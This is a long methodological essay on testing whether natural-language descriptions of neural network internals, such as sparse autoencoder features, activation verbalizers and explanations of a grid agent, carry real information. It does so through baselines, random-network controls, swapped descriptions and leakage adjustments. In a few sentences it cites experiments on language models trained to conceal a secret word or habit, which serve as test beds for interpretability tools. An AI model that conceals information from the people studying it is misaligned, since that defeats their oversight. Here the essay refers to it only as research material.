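Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each trained model and of several randomised copies. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features and then served as the reader in a fuzzing test. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped. A control that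 replaced each word's input vector with fresh random noise scored close to chance, which shows that the method can produce low scores.

The main reason seems to be that features of random networks often respond to a single word. One feature of an untrained network was active on the word "papers", and was correctly described that way. Information about the input word still passes through random weights, so the description is true of the feature but reveals nothing that the network learned. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of those also had accurate descriptions. The average score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues say that trained networks may well contain much more than random ones, and that their result concerns only what can be concluded from the scores.

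A related control keeps the trained network but restricts what the autoencoder can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started each feature's direction at random and let it turn by at most 37 degrees during training. GPT-4o-mini identified activating text from the descriptions with 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder of the same type. That limit still leaves a lot of room for learning, so the similar accuracies are weaker evidence than they appear. When the researchers instead randomly fixed which inputs each feature responds to, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

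Korznikov and colleagues tested each feature on 50 activating and 50 other sequences, so accuracy equalled balanced accuracy. Heap and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which fails the extra labels test, as balanced accuracy does. Neither measure penalises broad descriptions much, so F1 at natural base rates might show a larger gap between learned and random features. That would be worth checking before concluding that descriptions of trained and random networks are equally good.

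The gap between trained and randomised networks can also be larger in other settings. Heap and colleagues found lower scores for randomised networks when the models were small, and they cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on chess, in which trained networks gave much more meaningful features than random ones. They expect text to be sparse, with any given concept appearing rarely, and they expect this sparse structure to line up with meaning. This may not hold in board games, where a useful concept such as a knight fork is not necessarily rare. The grid agent's input already labels the type of each object, so even an untrained unit might respond to keys. An untrained unit is much less likely to be active only when the agent has seen a key and is on its way back to it.

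To run this control on an agent, the researcher can play the trained agent's recorded observations through an untrained copy, so that both networks receive the same frames. An untrained agent acting on its own would probably spend much of its time bumping into walls, which would give the two test sets different base rates. Heap and colleagues gave the random weights the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each layer. In the larger models, this produced results closer to the trained network's than the original starting weights did, so it is the more demanding comparison. The explainer, the reader and the scoring have to stay the same for both networks. The researcher also has to give a recurrent copy the whole episode in order, because random weights can preserve traces of earlier frames and might produce a unit that appears to remember the key.

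## Subtracting what the reader predicts without the description

A reader who has never watched the grid agent can still predict much of what it does from the rules and the reward, by assuming that it plays sensibly, as trained agents usually do. If the agent faces a key it needs, it will probably pick up the key, and if it faces a wall, it will probably turn. These correct predictions count towards the score of whatever description the reader has.

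The problem also affects tests on language models. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, describes a hypothetical explainer that answers every calculus question with a short calculus lesson. If the model under study usually gets calculus right, the lessons help a reader predict its answers, even though the explainer knows nothing about the model. The chess advice that o3 wrote without seeing the engine's moves helped a weaker player for the same reason.

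### The baseline and the gain

The remedy is to run the test twice. The no-description baseline is the score of the same reader on the same test items with the description removed. The gain is the difference between the two scores, and the normalised gain divides it by the room left above the baseline:

$$\text{gain} = S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{normalised gain} = \frac{S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}}{1 - S_{\text{without}}}$$

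Suppose a reader correctly predicts the grid agent's next action at 13 of 20 moments with state descriptions, and at 11 of 20 without them. The descriptions raise the reader's score from 0.55 to 0.65, a gain of 0.10. Dividing this by 0.45, the largest gain possible, gives a normalised gain of 0.22. Mayne and colleagues introduced normalised gain and report values of 11% to 37% for language models' explanations.

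Only the description should differ between the two runs. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the reader first sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, and then sees the same material plus the explanation. Mayne and colleagues also tested a baseline in which the reader saw neither the explanation nor the model's original answer. Among six Qwen models, the smallest then had the largest gain, though it had the lowest in the main experiment. This model gave nearly the same answer to everything, so a reader could learn a lot from seeing one of its answers. Its gain was inflated because it included the benefit of seeing the answer. The same would happen with an agent if the reader saw its last action only in the run with descriptions.

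People have to make the baseline predictions before they see the description, because they can't forget it afterward. A model reader can do the two in either order, since each run can start in a fresh conversation. Hong and Roth had both kinds of reader make the baseline predictions first. People may do better the second time just because they have had longer to think. Asking some of them to predict again without a description would measure that effect.

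The normalised gain becomes erratic when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 0.95 on 100 items, one extra correct prediction gives a normalised gain of 0.20, and one extra mistake gives −0.20. Mayne and colleagues warn about this and average the accuracies before dividing, which is much steadier than averaging ratios.

A gain is also a net figure. A gain of 0.10 on 100 items could mean that the descriptions corrected ten predictions and spoiled none, or that they corrected thirty and spoiled twenty. Explainers that produce these two results are very different, and anyone who has the reader's predictions with and without the descriptions can count both kinds of change.

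### Giving the reader the wrong description

A description can raise the score without being about the state it is meant to describe. It may reveal something general about the agent, such as that it fetches keys before it visits doors, or it may prompt the reader to think harder. The swapped-description control detects this by giving the reader a description of another unit or state.

| What the reader receives | Accuracy |
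|---|---|
| No description | 0.55 |
| A description of another moment | 0.62 |
| The right description | 0.75 |

With these invented numbers, 0.07 of the 0.20 gain comes from having any description of this agent, and 0.13 comes from having the right one. But the control can't replace the baseline, because wrong descriptions can mislead. A reader who believes the agent is heading for the north room will do worse than chance when it is heading south. If the swapped descriptions had scored 0.40, the right ones would have beaten them by 0.35, but 0.15 of that difference would come from the wrong descriptions misleading the reader, so it makes sense to report all three scores.

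In a stricter version of the test, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. The models' own explanations produced normalised gains of 30% to 36%, depending on the family, and the replacements produced 28% to 33%.

Mayne and colleagues emphasise the difference, which was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points and statistically clear in all five families, and take it as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. But the replacements produced about nine tenths of the gain, so most of it came from reasons that another capable model would have given for the same answer. Some of those reasons may be true of both models, since models trained on similar text could well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. The gain alone doesn't show whether the reasons reflect shared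 reasoning or are only a plausible story.

Part of the gain also came from correcting the readers' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same on the new question, readers without explanations wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. A text that only made the original answer sound firm might have had some of the same effect.

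The stricter swap requires two agents that choose the same action at the same moment. When the key is in the north room, the grid agent that remembers the key and the one that always takes the first doorway on its right both turn right. Swapping their descriptions in those episodes doesn't change the next-action score, since both descriptions lead the reader to predict a right turn. The swap lowers the score only when the reader also has to predict what each agent would do with the key in the south room.

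### The gain in bits

The same subtraction works for the log score. With logarithms to base 2, the result is the gain in bits, which is the average rise in the log-probability of the true answer:

$$\text{gain in bits} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{q_i(y_i \mid d_i, x_i)}{q_i(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $q_i(y_i \mid d_i, x_i)$ is the probability the reader gives the true answer $y_i$ after seeing the description $d_i$ and the other material $x_i$, and the denominator is the same probability without the description. A score of one bit means the description doubled the probability of the true answer.

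| Moment | True action | Probability without | Probability with | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | Step forward | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Junction, key in the north room | Turn right | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Junction, key in the south room | Turn left | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| At the locked door without the key | Turn left | 0.48 | 0.24 | −1 |

The average gain is 0.25 bits. The largest possible gains, with every probability in the fourth column equal to 1, would have been 0.15, 1.32, 1.32 and 1.06 bits, an average of 0.96. The descriptions therefore supplied about a quarter of the information the reader was missing. Less is available if the policy is random, because no description can remove the 0.97 bits of uncertainty in a 60/40 choice.

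On this measure, an overconfident reader loses many bits on its mistakes, so any text that makes it more cautious will produce a gain, even if the text has nothing to do with the agent. Swapped descriptions would produce much the same gain, so the control that uses them is at least as important here as for accuracy.

### Agents that explore before they rescue

An early experiment on agents shows how much the baseline depends on whether the agent does what people expect. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated search-and-rescue task with twenty rooms, where an engineer can clear rubble and a medic can rescue victims, who may be hidden under the rubble. The agents followed one of three policies. Exploiting agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, exploring agents visited every room first, and fixed agents ignored the rubble and victims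 and moved in a set pattern.

Zhang and colleagues had a language model explain an agent's action and then predict the next one. The model was GPT-4, according to *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper on the same method. Zhang and colleagues tested the model under three conditions. In the first, it received only the current observation. In the second, it received examples of states and the actions the agent took in them. In the third, it received a "behaviour representation", the list of yes-or-no tests that a decision tree trained to imitate the agent had applied to reach its action.

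Some test moments were ambiguous, meaning exploring and exploiting agents would take the same action now but different actions next. The table gives accuracy for the next action, with normalised gains calculated from the published figures.

| Agent and moment | Observation only | Example states and actions | Decision path | Normalised gain from the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting, distant goal | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
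| Exploiting, goal one step away | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.40 | −0.71 |
| Exploiting, ambiguous | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Exploring, distant goal | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Exploring, goal one step away | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Exploring, ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Fixed pattern | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

In ambiguous moments, the decision path led to similar accuracy for both agents, 0.85 for the exploiting agent and 0.90 for the exploring agent. Without the path, GPT-4 predicted that the agent would clear rubble at once, which was right 80% of the time for the exploiting agent but only 30% of the time for the exploring agent. The normalised gain is therefore 0.25 for the exploiting agent and 0.86 for the exploring agent. A researcher who had tested only the exploiting agent would have concluded that the decision path added little.

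People made the same assumption. In a follow-up study with ten participants, they found it useful to ask the model further questions about the exploring agent, whose actions surprised them, but not about the exploiting agent.

Descriptions can also lower the score. When the exploiting agent was one step from its goal, giving the reader the decision path reduced accuracy from 0.65 to 0.40. Zhang and colleagues explain that the path contains only the tests behind the current action, so once that action has achieved the goal, the path contains little about what comes next. A description that is true of the current step can still distract the reader from better clues about the next one.

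#### Right about the action, wrong about the reason

Given example states and actions, the model predicted the fixed agent's next action with an accuracy of 0.65 according to the table of results, although the text gives 60%. It had identified the agent's repeated moves north and south, and the rule that an agent in the northernmost row can't go further north. But it never identified why the agent moved this way, and it recognised the fixed strategy in only 5% of its explanations.

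With the decision path, the model recognised the strategy in 80% of its explanations but predicted only 40% of the actions. The examples raised action accuracy by 0.30 and the path by only 0.05, but the explanations were true more often with the path. Zhang and colleagues could see this because they also marked the stated strategy and intent by hand. They could do this because they had built the policies and knew the right answers.

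#### What the numbers can support

Each accuracy in the table comes from 20 moments, ten for the engineer and ten for the medic. The exploiting agent's rise from 0.80 to 0.85 is one more correct prediction, so its normalised gain of 0.25 could easily have been zero or negative. The exploring agent's rise from 6 to 18 correct predictions is much too large to be luck. The rough 95% intervals are 0.15 to 0.52 for its accuracy of 0.30 and 0.70 to 0.97 for its accuracy of 0.90.

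A more serious limitation is that the model that predicted the action had also written the explanation and still had the decision path in view. The gains therefore measure the value of the path, and may be only weak evidence of the explanation's value. In the observation-only condition, the model also wrote an explanation before predicting, so this was not a pure no-description baseline. To test the explanations, a researcher would give them to a second model that had never seen the path, and compare its predictions with those it makes from the observation alone.

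The decision tree matched the agents' actions 83% to 100% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues generated explanations only for moments when the two matched. This avoids explaining actions the agents never took, but it probably leaves out some of the moments that are hardest to explain.

### Readers who do the agent's job instead of predicting it

GPT-4's assumption about rubble was visible because one of the agents violated it. But when an agent or model behaves much as the reader would, the reader can score well by ignoring the description and doing the task. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published evidence that this happens in tests with language-model readers.

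The study used text classifiers, which assign each text to a class, on six datasets, including film reviews, news stories and short biographies labelled by profession. The readers were four language models with 8 to about 14 billion parameters, and each had to predict which class the classifier had chosen for a text. Half of the test texts were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a reader that always gave the correct class would score 0.5.

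The smallest prompt contained only a description of the task and the names of the classes. A larger one added 20 example texts with the classifier's predictions. The remaining prompts added explanations of three types: concepts that the classifier associates with each class, the words that contributed most to its predictions, or sentences justifying them. The explanations covered the classes or the examples but never the test texts.

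#### High scores from class names alone

Readers given only the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The test set was balanced so that the classifier was wrong on half the texts. Even a reader who matched the classifier on every text it got right would therefore need to match it on 40% of its errors to score 0.7 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably many of the misclassified texts are ambiguous, and the reader and the classifier resolve them in the same way. Balancing the test set was a good precaution, but it did not prevent high scores from readers who knew nothing about the classifier.

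Explanations changed the predictions only slightly. For three of the four readers, average scores lay between 0.64 and 0.68 whatever the prompt contained. Concepts generally added one to three points over the matching baseline, word lists helped only one reader significantly, and written justifications helped none of them reliably. The fourth reader, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with most types of explanation than with none. Averaged over readers and datasets, any two prompts led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of the texts.

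Poché and colleagues call their account of this the shortcut hypothesis: the readers mainly classify the text themselves, and the explanations make small adjustments. Several other results fit it:

- On film reviews, readers with no example texts gave the correct class more than 90% of the time, but matched the classifier on only about half of the texts. They were judging the reviews and not predicting the classifier.
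- For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the classifier's concept for "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 0.712 on this set.
- Telling the reader explicitly to imitate a classifier, even when it disagreed, generally lowered the scores.
- The clearest gains came on texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the reader's own judgement was less useful.

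As Poché and colleagues acknowledge, none of this proves that the readers ignored the explanations. The explanations may have contained little that the readers didn't already know. The film reviews are the strongest evidence for the shortcut, because the readers' answers followed the correct labels even where the classifier's did not.

#### Hiding the names of the answers

One response is to hide the class names. If the options are "Class 0" and "Class 1", the reader can't choose one by recognising a dentist, and has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. An earlier study by Poché and others introduced this version of the test, which produces larger differences between explanation methods.

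To see what those differences measured, Poché and colleagues added a deliberately empty explanation. It gives each class's own name as its concept, so the explanation for "surgeon" is "surgeon". When the reader could already see the class names, its score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.002. When the names were hidden, it beat every real method, scoring on average 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real method, a sparse autoencoder.

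The empty explanation scored higher because it identified Class 0 as "surgeon", so the reader could classify the texts as before. By subtraction, the sparse autoencoder scored about 0.116 higher than no explanation. That entire difference could have come from words like "teeth" revealing which label meant "dentist". Removing class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because synonyms and related words also reveal them.

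The same problem arises when experimenters replace "turn left" and "turn right" with "action 1" and "action 2" to stop the reader from using common sense about mazes. A description that lets the reader work out which number means "left" will raise the score, even if it contains nothing about this agent's memory or plans. A list of what the numbered actions do serves as the equivalent of the class-naming baseline. If a description scores no higher than that list, the test has shown only that the description helps the reader decode the labels.

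#### Choosing harder items

The readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so Poché and colleagues caution that larger or better models might behave differently. They also used only tasks that the readers had almost certainly met in training or could solve from general knowledge. They recommend that researchers:

- include extra cases in which the classifier is wrong;
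- add a baseline that does nothing but leak the labels;
- use several readers, prefer more capable ones and report their results separately;
- run enough repetitions for stable estimates, and report effect sizes as well as significance;
- choose new or difficult tasks that a reader can't solve from existing knowledge.

For an agent, the counterpart of a classifier's error is an action that a sensible player would not take, such as walking past a key it needs. A researcher can find such moments by comparing the agent with a stronger agent, or with a planner that knows the whole map. Selecting the moments that the baseline reader got wrong produces a false gain. Suppose the reader guesses between two actions at random, and the researcher keeps only the moments it got wrong. The baseline score on those moments is 0, but on a second attempt with a meaningless description, the reader will get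 about half of them right, for an apparent gain of 0.5. Most of this error disappears if another reader chooses the moments, or if the researcher measures the baseline again after choosing them.

### Explanations that failed to beat the control

Mills and colleagues designed ALMANACS to make general knowledge less useful. They wrote yes-or-no questions with no objectively correct answer, on topics such as moral dilemmas, hiring and flattery, and used them to test two small language models. The reader was GPT-4. For each test question, it received the ten most similar questions from a separate set, along with the probability of "yes" that the tested model had given to each. In every condition except the control, each example also came with an explanation.

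The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and GPT-4's predictions. It measures how far GPT-4's average log-probability falls below a perfect predictor's, so lower is better. The drop in score from the control to an explanation equals the gain in bits, apart from the base of the logarithm.

| What came with the examples | Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion parameters | Vicuna, 7 billion parameters |
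|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Words with the most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Words with the largest integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No explanation method reliably beat the control. In the best result on a single topic, prediction error fell from 0.19 to 0.15 on questions that tempt a model to flatter. In the worst, it rose from 0.12 to 0.27 when Vicuna's own reasons misled GPT-4 on questions about the model's awareness of its situation. GPT-4 predicted equally well from the examples alone as it did with explanations. Without the control, a researcher could have seen that GPT-4 with explanations predicted better than a simple average of past answers (0.15 and 0.17) and credited the explanations.

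The models and the reader date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current explanations. A more recent paper, *Would this change your answer?*, comes closer to testing descriptions of internal states. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with a language model and judged whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In one case, the model had misread a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min", and the edit renamed them "a" and "b". In some conditions, Opus could also request plain-English information about the model's activations from any of three tools. One of these, a natural-language autoencoder, describes the activation vector at each word Opus selects.

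None of the tools helped readers predict better than they did from the conversation alone. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma 3 27B, the change in the area under the ROC curve lay between −0.012 and +0.004 in every setting tested, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers. The descriptions did change the readers' answers, but they omitted the relevant fact or misled the reader often enough to offset the cases in which they helped. They usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would remove and the behaviour in question, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they almost never stated that one caused the other. A check of the autoencoder's output found such a statement in only 0.6% of cases.

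The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier experiments on models trained to hide a secret or a strange habit. The researchers suggest that the descriptions of those models contained something absent from the conversation, such as the secret word, whereas ordinary behaviour is caused by text the reader can already see. If that is right, the grid agent at the junction is a promising place to look for a gain, because the key's location is in the agent's memory but not in its current view.

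### Interpreting a small gain

A small gain may reflect a strong reader or an easy task. In data from Mayne and colleagues, the weakest reader, Qwen3 32B, improved from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations, while the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. The first gain was more than twice the second, although the explanations were of the same kind. Normalising the gains gives 0.34 and 0.23, which narrows the gap but does not close it. A gain therefore depends on both the description and the reader, so gains measured with different readers are not directly comparable.

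A description can make a stronger reader's predictions worse, not just improve them less. *Would this change your answer?* also reports an attempt to train models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A researcher who tested only a weak reader would have counted the training as a success.

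The possible improvement over the baseline can also be smaller than the formula assumes, because a perfect score may be impossible. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly and found that their answers varied. A reader who always predicted the most frequent answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78% for one model and 91% for the other. The measured gains were about 35% for both, so randomness explains some of the shortfall but not most of it. For an agent, the researcher can calculate the highest achievable score from the saved action probabilities by averaging the probability of the policy's most likely action. If that score is 0.80, the baseline is 0.60 and the score with descriptions is 0.70, the normalised gain is only 0.25, even though the descriptions produced half of the possible improvement.

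A researcher can test this objection by giving the same reader a description known to be good. Mills and colleagues did this by replacing the language model with a simple formula of five variables, which they could explain correctly. GPT-4's divergence was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague account of which variables mattered, and 0.16 with the exact weights. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, these are gains of about 0.35 and 0.55 bits over no explanation. GPT-4 could evidently use a good explanation, which makes it harder to blame the reader for the failures on real models. But the formula was simpler than a language model, so the check does not prove that GPT-4 could have used a true explanation of one.

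For the grid world, a researcher can write a short program that records where the key is and goes back for it, and truthfully describe the program's memory at each junction. If these descriptions raise the reader's accuracy from 0.5 to nearly 1, the reader and the task are good enough to reveal a useful description. A gain close to zero from the trained agent's descriptions at the same junctions would then count against those descriptions. If the true descriptions don't improve the reader's accuracy, the test can't distinguish good descriptions from bad ones, and the researcher needs another reader or other test moments.

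## Checking whether the description adds anything to the observation

A gain over the no-description baseline shows that the text helped the reader, but the text may still contain nothing from inside the agent. At the junction where the grid agent faces west with a doorway on each side, an explainer could write "the agent is about to turn right", which names the action. It could write "the agent is facing west between two doorways", which restates the observation and helps a reader who can't see it or has misread it. Or it could write "the agent will probably try the north room, because keys are usually there", which comes from the explainer's knowledge of the environment. Subtracting the baseline doesn't rule out any of these, because each improves the reader's predictions.

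### Text that names the action

Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) for explanations that give the answer away. The reader predicts each item three times: from the input alone, from the input and the explanation together, and from the explanation alone. If the reader is right from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking. The researcher then calculates one gain for the leaking items and another for the rest, and takes the plain average of the two, however many items each group contains:

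$$G_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\big(c_i(d,x) - c_i(x)\big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{G_0 + G_1}{2}$$

Here $k_i$ is 1 if item $i$ leaks and 0 if it doesn't, and $n_k$ is the number of items in the group. The value $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The prediction uses either the description $d$ and the input $x$ or the input alone.

Suppose a reader predicts the grid agent's next action at 100 moments:

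| Can the reader get the action from the description alone? | Moments | Correct without the description | Correct with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 48 | 76 | 0.35 |
| No | 20 | 10 | 9 | −0.05 |
| All moments | 100 | 58 | 85 | 0.27 |

The ordinary gain is 0.27, but the leakage-adjusted score is (0.35 − 0.05)/2 = 0.15. All of the improvement comes from moments when the reader could have ignored the observation and read the action directly from the description. At the other 20 moments, the descriptions made the reader's predictions slightly worse on average.

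Hase and colleagues used the measure on two language tasks, with a small language model as the reader. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that one network could make all three predictions. On commonsense questions, one system's explanations let the reader predict its answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for human explanations and human answers. But the system's explanations had a leakage-adjusted score of −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations, each with a 95% interval of about ±4 points.

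A good reason for an answer often identifies the answer, so leaking isn't a fault in itself. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on the commonsense questions and 97% on the other task. Three of the researchers also took the reader's role on 600 items and agreed with the model about leakage on 78% of them. In two thirds of the disagreements, the researchers could find the answer in the text when the model could not. Crowd workers tended to rate explanations higher when they leaked, so their ratings don't help detect leakage.

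#### What the average leaves in

An explainer that only names the agent's action can still do well after the adjustment, because leaking items make up half of the score. Suppose the reader finds the action in 98 of 100 such descriptions and misreads the other two. If the reader was right on 57 of the 98 without a description, the gain on leaking items is 41/98, or 0.42. If the two misread items show no change, the adjusted score is 0.21, which beats the 0.15 of the more varied descriptions above. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also warns that the averaging can fail when leakage is very frequent. Reporting both gains, and the number of items behind each, makes the problem visible.

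A short list of actions also puts some items in the wrong group. With five options, a reader who learns nothing from a description will still guess the action correctly a fifth of the time, and those items will count as leaking.

Deleting words such as "right" from the text is no more reliable than deleting class names. *RORA* (2024) argues that paraphrased answers still distort the leakage-adjusted score. It instead detects the words that probably leak the answer, generates edited versions of the explanations as extra training data, and trains a reader that doesn't depend on the leak.

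#### A chess explainer that writes down the move

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, a system for which predicting the next move would be trivial. QUEEN joins a language model of 3 billion parameters to Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess network that doesn't use language. Extra layers let the language model read Leela's hidden states, which contain one vector for each of the 64 squares. The output is a paragraph of prose, followed by fixed lines for the best move, the expected continuation, three promising moves and an evaluation.

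A reader can predict QUEEN's move correctly every time by copying it from the line labelled as the best move. Removing that line changes little, because the prose typically names the move as well. A perfect prediction score would therefore be no evidence about what the hidden states represent. This is not a defect in QUEEN, which is meant to recommend moves and reached an estimated rating of 2697, close to that of a median grandmaster.

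The test is less trivial if Leela is the agent. Bhaskar and colleagues tested QUEEN on 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were almost equally good, and it chose Leela's move in only 46.2% of them. A reader who used the move in QUEEN's text to predict Leela's would therefore be wrong on more than half of these positions. Bhaskar and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign that QUEEN does more than copy Leela's move and write a justification for it. For anyone who wants a description of Leela, the disagreement is a problem, because it shows that text can draw on a network's hidden states and still justify a different decision.

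If an explainer tends to name the agent's actions, the simplest remedy is to ask the reader a question the description doesn't directly answer, such as what the agent would have done if the key had been in the other room.

### Text that restates the input

The best evidence on descriptions that restate the input comes from language models. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026, ICML) examines methods in which one language model, the explainer, answers questions about the activations of another, the target. The target takes the place of the agent. Information is privileged if an observer can get it only from the target's internals and not from its input.

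They tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation vector of a single token into the explainer, and the explainer needs no training if it is a copy of the target. LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) inserts the vectors of all tokens and fine-tunes the explainer to answer questions about them. Patchscopes had a more generous scoring rule. It produced one answer for each layer of the explainer, and an item counted as correct if any of these answers contained the right word.

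#### Answering without the activations

The task came from earlier work on these methods. The target processed a text about, for example, the United States, and the explainer had to name the country's currency. The six categories of question included the country a food comes from and the sport an athlete plays. For the baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, but no activations.

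| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT beat the baseline significantly on athletes' sports and playing positions with Llama, but it did significantly worse on foods. On average, access to the activations brought no benefit, because a model that can already name the American currency only needs to learn that the text was about the United States. High accuracy on this task therefore shows little about the target beyond the fact that its activations still contain the input.

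Both methods also did poorly when the explainer and the target were different models. With Llama as the target and Ministral as the explainer, LIT's accuracy ranged from 0 to 0.20 across categories. This is discouraging for work on agents, because a game-playing or robot policy that doesn't produce language can't serve as its own explainer.

#### Turning activations back into text

Li and colleagues then checked whether an explainer could be answering from a reconstruction of the input. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave an ordinary language model only the reconstructed text to answer from. When the reconstruction model had the vectors of all tokens, the answers were right 64% of the time on average, the same as LIT. With the vector of a single token, the reconstructions were much worse, but answers based on them still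 matched Patchscopes in about half of the categories. Reconstruction is therefore enough to explain LIT's scores, though the experiment doesn't show that LIT works this way.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a method. Their system rebuilds the source text from one activation vector, and a second model answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.608, compared with 0.492 for the best method that answers directly from activations. The questions were about the source text, so the direct methods weren't even the best at recovering the input. The same language model graded both the training and the test, which may have favoured the new system.

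*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this confound text inversion. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and the paper finds that text inversion explains many of their apparent successes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes training data on which text inversion doesn't solve the task. The improvements were significant but modest.

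### Text that contains the explainer's own knowledge

To separate the explainer's knowledge from the target's, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies and interviews of invented people. These gave each person a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music and board game. The explainer never saw this material, so it could learn the facts only from the target's activations. In one version, the facts matched the associations of each person's name. In another, the researchers shuffled the same facts among the people, and in a third, the names and facts were entirely made up.

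| Accuracy on country of origin (Llama) | Text and question only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy names and facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT scored 0.72, double the baseline. Shuffling the facts reduced its score to 0.03, even though the target had learned the shuffled facts. The explainer's answers for the shuffled target matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. It was apparently predicting a country from the sound of the name. On the fantasy people, both methods scored zero for all six attributes.

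Li and colleagues also trained explainers on fantasy facts. When the target had learned facts from the same fantasy world, LIT's accuracy averaged 0.24 over the six attributes. When the target had learned nothing about the people in that world, it averaged 0.27, where a faithful explainer would have scored 0. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Even so, what the target had learned made no visible difference to the explainer's accuracy. The keyword-only chess descriptions also drew on the chess knowledge of their explainer, o3.

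Li and colleagues tested only two methods, on models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly on question answering, so their study doesn't show that every explainer merely restates or guesses. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a contrary result. Its test models were fine-tuned copies of one base model, each trained to conceal a different word. When three copies received the same prompt, an explainer trained only on the base model gave a different answer for each. Text inversion can't account for the differences, because the text was the same.

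### An explainer that sees only the observation

For an agent, the counterpart of Li and colleagues' baseline is an observation-only explainer. It receives what the agent saw but none of the internal state, and writes descriptions for the same reader in the same format. If the reader predicts as well from these descriptions as from those written from the internal state, the test shows no benefit from looking inside the agent.

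The researcher has to decide how many frames to give the control explainer. If it gets only the latest frame, the comparison measures what memory and internal computation contribute together. If it gets every frame since the start of the episode, it can work out where the key was. Suppose the reader scores 0.80 with descriptions from the state, 0.60 with descriptions from the latest frame and 0.79 with descriptions from the whole history. The state descriptions then contain the agent's memory, but almost nothing that someone watching the whole episode closely would have missed. It makes sense to run both versions.

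QUEEN includes a test close to this control, which replaced Leela's hidden states with a written list of the pieces and their squares and repeated the early training. The rating fell from 1782 to 514, and the share of tactical puzzles in which the first move was not a mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. The hidden states supplied chess knowledge that the small language model couldn't work out from the board. A more capable observer might be able to, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, reached 2201 without Leela's states. A weak observation-only explainer makes the agent's internals look more informative than they are, so the control should use both a copy of the explainer and the most capable model available.

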